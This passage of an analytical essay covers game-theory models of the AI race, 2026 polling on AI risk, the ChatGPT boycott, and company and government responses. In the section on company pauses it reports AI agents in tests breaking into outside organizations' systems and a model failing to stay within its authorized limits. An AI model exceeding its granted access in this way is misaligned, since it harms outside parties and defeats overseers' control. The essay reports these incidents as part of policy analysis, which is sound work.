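The result does not depend on D, so a player who compares only these two outcomes will deploy whenever the result is positive, however bad the catastrophe would be.

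The table shows an invented case in which AGI is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has a 60 percent chance of being safe, and the second player gets nothing.

| Expected result for one player | Catastrophe costs 200 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys first | −30 | −750 |
| Lets the rival deploy | −80 | −800 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, the player is 50 better off deploying than letting the rival do so, but both players would be better off still if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of AGI values for which this happens the *suicide region*. When the catastrophe causes a loss of 200, the region runs from about 17 to 150. When the loss is 2,000, the upper limit rises to 1,350. A more serious danger therefore widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss, even though it doesn't make them any keener to deploy.

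One of the two strong assumptions behind the result is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the second player received half the value, being first would bring no advantage, so neither player would have a reason to hurry.

The other assumption is that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same time and with an equally dangerous system. If waiting could delay deployment, D would matter again. In Tan's model, more time for research makes AGI safer, so a pause that held up both players would reduce the risk for both. Tan removes that possibility from the final decision by comparing a player who leads with a player who follows at the same moment. Nuclear deterrence differs because a country that decides against a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also holds back, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes both more cautious.

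D drops out whenever each player would lose as much from the other's accident as from its own, even if the players are not equally vulnerable. The danger does deter when an accident mainly hurts the company that causes it. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model companies that can win a race by neglecting safety, but a careless winner loses the prize if it has an accident. If accidents are likely enough, every company does best to be careful. A warning that a product may fail and ruin its maker is therefore much closer to a personal-harm warning than a warning about extinction is.

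Matters are worse if each player thinks its own system is the safer one. Tan calls the extra reason to deploy the *saviour premium*:

D × (own chance of being safe − rival's chance of being safe)

Suppose a company believes that its system is 60 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 50 percent. If a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm, the company expects 20 fewer units of harm if it gets there first instead of its rival. If a catastrophe would do 2,000 units, the difference is 200. Taking warnings about the size of the catastrophe more seriously therefore gives the company more reason to get there first. Both companies can believe that their own system is the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

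Tan therefore expects that even a limited AI disaster would end the race only if it led to rules that changed what the players stood to gain or lose. One such rule would make a developer deposit money before deploying a system and forfeit it if the system had no independent safety certificate. Unlike the catastrophe, this penalty would fall on only one player, so it would not cancel out when that player compares its options. Removing the suicide region entirely would require a deposit of twice D, which is impossible when D is the end of civilization, but a smaller deposit would still help.

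Another rule would guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the invented case, the loser would need about 47 percent of the prize if the loss from catastrophe is set at 200, and almost 50 percent if it is set at 2,000. Inspections could reassure each side that the other was still far from AGI. They could also set off a final sprint if one side learned that its rival was close, so Tan would combine them with sharing the prize. All of these rules need a body with authority over both players.

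### When holding back is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline programme and a faster one that gives less priority to safety, and exactly one of them develops AGI. If the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk of going faster, both have reason to accelerate. If the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable because a country would hurt itself by breaking it.

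A small game with invented numbers shows how this fits with Tan's result. The first country to develop AGI gets 100 and the other gets 40. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it is certain to be first. If AGI comes from an accelerated programme, both countries also face an expected loss from catastrophe, which is either 20 or 80.

| Expected loss and own choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
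|---|---|---|
| Loss of 20: hold back | 70 | 20 |
| Loss of 20: accelerate | 80 | 50 |
| Loss of 80: hold back | 70 | −40 |
| Loss of 80: accelerate | 20 | −10 |

With a loss of 20, a country does better by accelerating no matter what its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a loss of 80, it does better to hold back if its rival also holds back, so the game becomes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

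But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is 30 better than holding back at either level of loss, because the loss cancels out, as in Tan's model. Tan gives the same explanation for the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues, who study countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan studies a race already under way.

Most real decisions probably fall somewhere between, because a country does not know what its rival will do. Let q be the probability it gives to the rival accelerating, G the gain from accelerating (30 in this game) and C the expected loss. Accelerating is worthwhile if

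G > (1 − q) × C

Tan's race is the case where q is 1 and C no longer matters. When C is 80, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than about 62 percent likely to accelerate. When C is 800, that threshold rises to 96 percent. A warning that raises C therefore makes a self-interested country more cautious, unless it is almost certain that its rival will accelerate.

This may be less clear-cut for real governments, because they have to guess at C and q, and the game leaves out companies, elections and slower progress along the way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accounting for existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. These models show which beliefs would make restraint rational, but not whether anyone holds them.

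### Competitors, hostility and information

More competitors usually make restraint harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be. A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's level of care is 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

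A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its *enmity* if another team's AI succeeds. Enmity measures how much the team minds losing. An enmity of 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster, and 0 means that the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, their skill could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither knows its own or the other's skill. Lowering its care by one percentage point makes a team one point more likely to win. Winning is worth something only if the AI works, which at a care level of 0.5 happens half the time, so the change adds half a point to the team's chance of winning with a working AI. But it also makes disaster one point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which reduces that chance by half a point. The two effects balance, so both teams settle at 0.5 and the chance of disaster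 is 50 percent.

| Teams | Enmity | What teams know about skill | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nothing | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | Nothing | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Their own | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | Everyone's | 67% |

All five rows are calculated from their formulas, with skill ranging from 0 to 1. Every team shares the disaster in every row, but the danger ranges from 0 to 80 percent, so shared harm alone does not determine the danger. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger, because losing to a rival who succeeds is then less bad.

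In this example, the race is more dangerous when the teams know more about how skilled they are. A team that knows it is weak cuts back on care to catch up, and a leader who knows that a rival is close has to do the same. The information here concerns how close the teams are to building AI. In the model, the teams always know how dangerous carelessness is, so the result does not show that warnings about the danger backfire. But a laboratory that publishes frightening test results may both warn its rivals about the danger and reveal how far ahead it is.

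### Impatience in the face of extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, describe another way in which a warning could weaken the will to act. People value future benefits less if they may not live to enjoy them. If m is a person's yearly risk of dying and M is humanity's yearly risk of extinction, a selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit by

(1 − m)(1 − M)

for each year of waiting. People who care about their descendants can partly ignore m, because their children may enjoy what they miss. They can't ignore M, because extinction would kill the children too.

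Someone who comes to believe that M is 5 percent a year therefore has less reason to invest in anything that pays off slowly. If they discount for no other reason, a benefit thirty years away is worth only about 21 percent of its full value to them. If projects that reduce the danger also take decades to pay off, a believable warning makes them less attractive too. This effect depends on the risk people believe in, whatever the true risk is.

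This seems to contradict Jones, whose model recommends spending more when the risk is higher, but the difference comes from what people think their spending achieves. In Jones's model, spending reduces the risk itself, so it is more valuable when the danger is greater. Growiec and Prettner allow for the same exception, since people who believe that a measure will work can support it and lower their estimate of M at the same time.

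This exception does not apply to a single user, because one person's spending does not change M. The warning only makes that person expect a shorter future. But a voter who thinks a treaty would work has a reason to support it, which is presumably why Growiec and Prettner recommend binding agreements, including international coordination on AI safety.

### Where AI risk fits the collective-harm description

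For users and the general public, AI catastrophe risk is clearly a collective harm, because they can't shelter from it and one person's restraint barely changes it. This is true whether they think the probability is 1 percent or 50 percent. Most employees at AI laboratories are in nearly the same position, except for the few whose knowledge or refusal could change what a company does.

The description fits developers only in part. If one company were far ahead, its leaders could greatly reduce the danger to everyone, including themselves, by stopping. Self-interest might then be enough to make them stop, if they believed the warning strongly enough. When several companies are level, one company's decision to stop may only change which of them causes the catastrophe. A warning that concerned a leader's own safety while her company was far ahead could therefore become a warning about shared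 harm once her rivals caught up.

States have more reason than companies to act, because they count the lives of all their citizens, and they can also regulate the companies. Cutting CFCs was in the United States' own interest even if no other country did so. With AI, the benefit of acting alone depends on how close foreign rivals are and whether they would keep developing it. Some measures are worthwhile only when countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider one that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but well worth the cost for a group of nations.

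A warning's effect on a company or state also depends on what it thinks its rivals believe. A government that receives secret evidence of danger may raise its own estimate of C but still expect its rival to race. If both governments see the same evidence, and each knows that the other has seen it, q can fall as well. Abraham and colleagues therefore expect the pressure to race to continue until the two sides have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

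Public statements can push q in the other direction. The encyclopedia entry *AI race* notes that when leaders and intellectuals describe AI as a winner-takes-all contest, they may make cooperation harder. A president who says the other side will never stop gives both countries a reason to race.

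## Polls and conduct on AI: what people, firms and governments have done

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). If AI catastrophe is a shared harm, we would expect worried people to keep using AI while supporting rules for everyone, and companies to ask for joint limits but hesitate to stop alone. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this prediction. But people who liked chatbots and doubted the warnings would also have kept using them. Some companies also did stop parts of their work alone.

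### How worried people say they are

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

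That wording is easy to agree with, because someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 can truthfully say that it concerns them. Other pollsters asked how likely or how large the danger was, and fewer people gave alarming answers. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. That poll dates from early summer, before the year's most publicized incidents and warnings, so opinion may also have changed in between.

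People also see more than one danger in AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order. Both dangers are shared harms for an ordinary person, but they may call for different rules.

The concern extends beyond the United States. In a Russian online survey from November, reported in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59 percent called fears of AI escaping human control definitely or more or less justified, and 31 percent called them exaggerated. Older respondents were more worried than younger ones.

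| Poll, 2026 | Sample and margin of error | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June (Jain) | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13–15 September (The Blaze) | 2,064 US adults online | The size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults, ±2.5 points | Whether AI models will harm people on their own | Most worried |
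| Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September | 1,202 US adults, ±3.5 points | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| Russian Field, 3–6 November (Komsomolskaya Pravda) | 1,800 Russian adults, ±2.3 points | Whether fears of losing control of AI are justified | 59% justified |

The warnings didn't persuade everyone equally. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. One possible explanation, based on Viscusi's updating formula, is that conservatives have less trust in the people giving the warnings. But Americans don't divide politically on every version of the question. In the Politico poll, 17 percent of each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

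### Support for rules, and how much voters care

Americans who worry about AI mostly want it regulated. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

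The CBS poll also found that Americans prefer slowing down to stopping. Most respondents expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from AI, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A country can't easily slow down and stay ahead of a rival unless the rival slows down too, so these answers make most sense as support for an agreement. But respondents may just as well have wanted both things without thinking about the conflict. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 percent said development was too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

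Support is lower when the question mentions halting development. In the Politico poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, 31 percent wanted it to continue and 22 percent didn't know. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative, but the institute campaigns for such standards and chose which alternatives to offer.

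People can tell a pollster they support a rule without giving anything up, so Jain's figures on voters' priorities give a better idea of how much they care. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Extinction seemed likely to 27 percent of voters, but 25 percent of voters held that view and didn't name AI. That leaves about 2 percent who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the share among voters who didn't expect it.

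This is a problem for the second claim. In the smog example, even selfish drivers who believed the warning would vote for a rule. Yet in early summer most voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were basing their votes on other issues. Perhaps they expected extinction to be centuries away, or thought no candidate could prevent it. Jain and his colleagues think that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

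Voters who do care about AI may not know whom to vote for. Labow reports that 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. In May, two-thirds of the 2,064 adults in CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) expected government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in company leaders. People who want a rule but expect nobody to write a good one have less reason to campaign for it.

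### More worry and more use

More Americans took up AI as these worries spread. Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) reports that 33 percent of adults had used a chatbot in 2024 and 49 percent had by February 2026, although Pew changed the question in between. According to a Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who had never used any AI tool fell from 33 percent in April 2025 to 27 percent in March 2026.

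Regular use has grown faster. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August. But Pew had already found in February that 27 percent of men and 20 percent of women used chatbots daily. The measured level depends heavily on how pollsters ask, so the rise within one series is more reliable than any single figure.

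In a December 2025 survey reported in Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), 70 percent of Americans were concerned about the growing use of AI and 77 percent used it, so at least 47 percent must have been both concerned and users. Forty-nine percent used AI every week, so at least 19 percent must have been both concerned and weekly users. This overlap limits how far rising worry and rising use can be explained by different people worrying and using AI. Without it, the two trends don't prove that anybody ignores their own fears. The survey asked about AI use in general, so the concerned users weren't necessarily afraid of extinction.

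A Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries found a similar pattern between countries (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Rich countries with many daily users tended to be more worried about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". The United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only countries where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. The Netherlands, Canada and Britain also ranked near the top for worry.

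Among individuals, by contrast, frequent users generally trust AI more and worry less. A country can therefore have many users and many worried people even if most of its heavy users aren't worried. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell says the survey can't show whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or whether people who already trust it use it more. He also suggests that people under a lot of stress may bring that mood to questions about AI. Young Americans better fit the description of worried users. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that they are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, and CBS's earlier polls found that they use it more than older people do.

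Three explanations fit the figures about equally well. Worried users may see, as the smog driver does, that quitting alone would achieve nothing. They may value the help with work or homework more than they fear a danger they think unlikely. Or they may tell pollsters they are concerned without believing it enough to act. Pollsters could separate the first explanation from the others by asking users whether they would give up the most advanced AI if everyone else had to as well. Users who said yes but kept using it in the meantime would fit the theory of shared harm.

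### The boycott of ChatGPT

Some people quit ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in 2026. In late January, a group of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties started QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel it. They objected that OpenAI's president and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting President Trump, and that the American immigration agency used a tool built on an OpenAI model. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* reports that 17,000 people had signed up by mid-February.

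The QuitGPT campaign grew much larger at the end of that month. Anthropic, maker of the rival chatbot Claude, had refused to supply the Pentagon without guarantees that the military wouldn't use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon. QuitGPT soon claimed that 2.5 million people had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Even if all 2.5 million were weekly users who quit, they would have been fewer than 3 in every 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

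App data give a better measure than the campaign's own count. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled between Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February. The number using it fell 13 percent that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. Some of this was probably the usual weekend dip, because American use was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier.

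ChatGPT grew despite any loss from the boycott. By June it had a billion monthly app users worldwide, 62 percent more than a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). It might have grown faster without the boycott, but nobody can tell from the total.

Many of the people who left ChatGPT apparently switched to another chatbot. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude became the most popular free app during the boycott. As with the spray cans of the 1970s, a good substitute made it easy to act on principle. But unlike people who gave up CFC sprays, who stopped paying for the chemical that did the harm, people who moved to Claude began supporting another company that builds advanced AI. The boycott punished one company for its politics and its military contract,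 so it provides little evidence of whether people would give up AI because of a catastrophe that all its leading developers might cause.

TechSpot reports that the backlash led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise extra safeguards against government surveillance of Americans, though TechSpot thought they left obvious loopholes. The protest barely reduced use, but it may still have changed the company's conduct. In *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, Caswell (2026) reports that QuitGPT was still campaigning in June and that its complaints included OpenAI's power, influence and future ambitions.

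### Warnings about harm to the user

AI also carries risks that people can reduce on their own. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may be harmed, but can avoid this by asking a doctor instead. A warning about such advice is a personal-harm warning, so if the first claim is right, people should heed it more readily than a warning about extinction.

Many people use chatbots for personal help despite the risks. Pew Research Center found that 21 percent of men and 19 percent of women use them for medical advice, and 8 percent of men and 11 percent of women use them for emotional support. In a Navigator Research focus group, a woman without health insurance said she had sent ChatGPT pictures of her freckles and asked whether she needed a doctor. Seeing a doctor would cost her money, so she may have understood the risk and accepted it.

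These surveys count users but don't show how warnings affected them. To find that out, researchers would have to compare people who had read a warning about medical errors with similar people who hadn't. Gallup found that daily users tend to trust AI to give accurate information. This could be because distrustful people protect themselves by staying away, or equally because people learn to trust a tool they use every day.

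Losing a job to AI is also a personal harm, but refusing to use AI offers little protection from it. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He can't prevent that by avoiding chatbots. An office worker with the same fear might sensibly learn to use AI to keep up with colleagues. Such workers would protect themselves in a way that adds to what worries them, like the drivers who may have left Salt Lake City to escape the smog. The CBS poll in September found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that those who want the government to restrict AI are especially likely to have this worry. A danger to their own livelihood may therefore make people want regulation even when it doesn't change how they use AI.

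### Employees who warned or resigned

People who work for AI companies know more about the danger than the public does. In a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, some of them asked the government to back an international effort to control the pace of development. Their request closely fits the second claim, because they looked beyond their own companies for a remedy despite working on the technology themselves.

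Resigning takes a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned before his shares in the company had vested, NDTV reported, and warned that AI could kill all humans. Resigning lost him money and by itself barely lowered his risk of dying, so narrow self-interest doesn't explain it. He may have wanted no part in the work, or expected that a public resignation would make others listen.

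The second motive would have been reasonable. The Blaze says warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to publish his call for a slowdown. This is one outlet's interpretation of events that happened close together, and Amodei had other reasons to write. If it is right, the employees had much more influence by speaking out than by withdrawing their labour.

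Resignations also attract attention because they are unusual. Most employees who heard the same arguments stayed, some because they doubt the danger and others because they think careful people should be the ones building the technology. Staying, like using a chatbot, is therefore weak evidence that someone disbelieves the warnings.

### Companies: pledges, pauses and a shelved release

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The race models predict similar behavior for a company that is level with its rivals.

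In September Amodei called for coordination instead. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps require rivals to agree. Even an agreement among American companies may need government help, because competitors who jointly limit production risk breaking antitrust law.

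However, companies may call for joint limits for reasons other than concern about catastrophe. Rules can protect established companies from newcomers or, as with DuPont and CFCs, create a profitable market. A company that thinks it is ahead would also like its rivals to slow down. But Anthropic accepted the evaluators before anyone else had to, which is harder to explain as an attempt to hold others back.

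The pauses of 2026 are better evidence that a company will sometimes stop alone. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also got into outside organizations' systems during tests, suspended some evaluations and its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused most remaining work in which its most capable models could use outside tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

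The companies took these steps though no law required them to and no agreement bound their rivals to do the same. But the timing suggests that incidents mattered more than warnings. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and many others signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies continued to train larger models. OpenAI's training pauses came three years later, after its own systems had harmed or threatened identifiable outsiders.

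Such an incident gives a company selfish reasons to stop. The victim can sue, customers can lose confidence, and legislators can start asking questions. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and a company might hold it back, much as a carmaker recalls a faulty car, even if it had no concern about extinction. These consequences fall mainly on the company responsible, so a warning about them is close to a personal-harm warning. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition that doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

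The warnings may still have affected how the companies understood the incidents. Managers who had spent years hearing that AI might escape human control would probably take a small escape more seriously than those who hadn't. Incidents and warnings also came together in the summer and autumn of 2026, and the incidents gave employees new reasons to speak out. The public record therefore can't show whether there would have been any pauses without the earlier warnings, or how long they would have lasted.

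The evidence against the third claim would be clearer if a leading company had stopped for a long time because of the shared danger alone, with no failure of its own to repair. None of these pauses fits that description, but they do show that companies can stop when they think they must, and that two weeks without some kinds of training didn't seem too great a loss.

### Governments: which measures bind anyone

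California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California's also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger but, as passed in 2025, doesn't require developers to have outside audits.

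The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to the public at large. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But a law that came into force in July postponed the Act's separate duties on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, the *National Law Review* reported.

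On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier the United States had announced a dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, but neither country agreed to limit what it builds.

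| Measure | Whom it binds | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | The largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The largest developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Developers offering models in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
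| White House accord | Nobody, in law | None |
| US–China dialogue | Nobody | None |

For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the largest European fine would be $600 million, while a $1 million fine would equal about half an hour of sales. If the state laws work, they will therefore do so mainly by giving regulators, journalists and rivals information they can use. Public complaints about Chinese factories worked in a similar way, but the regulator there already had pollution limits to enforce. Neither state has set a comparable limit on how dangerous an AI system may be.

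The voluntary measures may still be useful. An incident channel could make each government slightly less certain that the other will race regardless, and a company may be more willing to accept an auditor when its competitors have promised to do the same. But most of the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment broke similar promises when they didn't know where the danger began.

Some politicians want to go much further. The Blaze reports that in September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and that Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race. Ortutay and Sanders found that 67 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so public support doesn't explain his refusal. The refusal is consistent with Olson's theory, since a few companies have a great deal at stake and most voters rank other issues higher.

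All the binding measures in the table predate the incidents and warnings of summer 2026, and the two that governments produced afterwards are non-binding. This only weakly supports the idea that warnings about AI work through institutions. But legislation takes time. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, for example, thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs.
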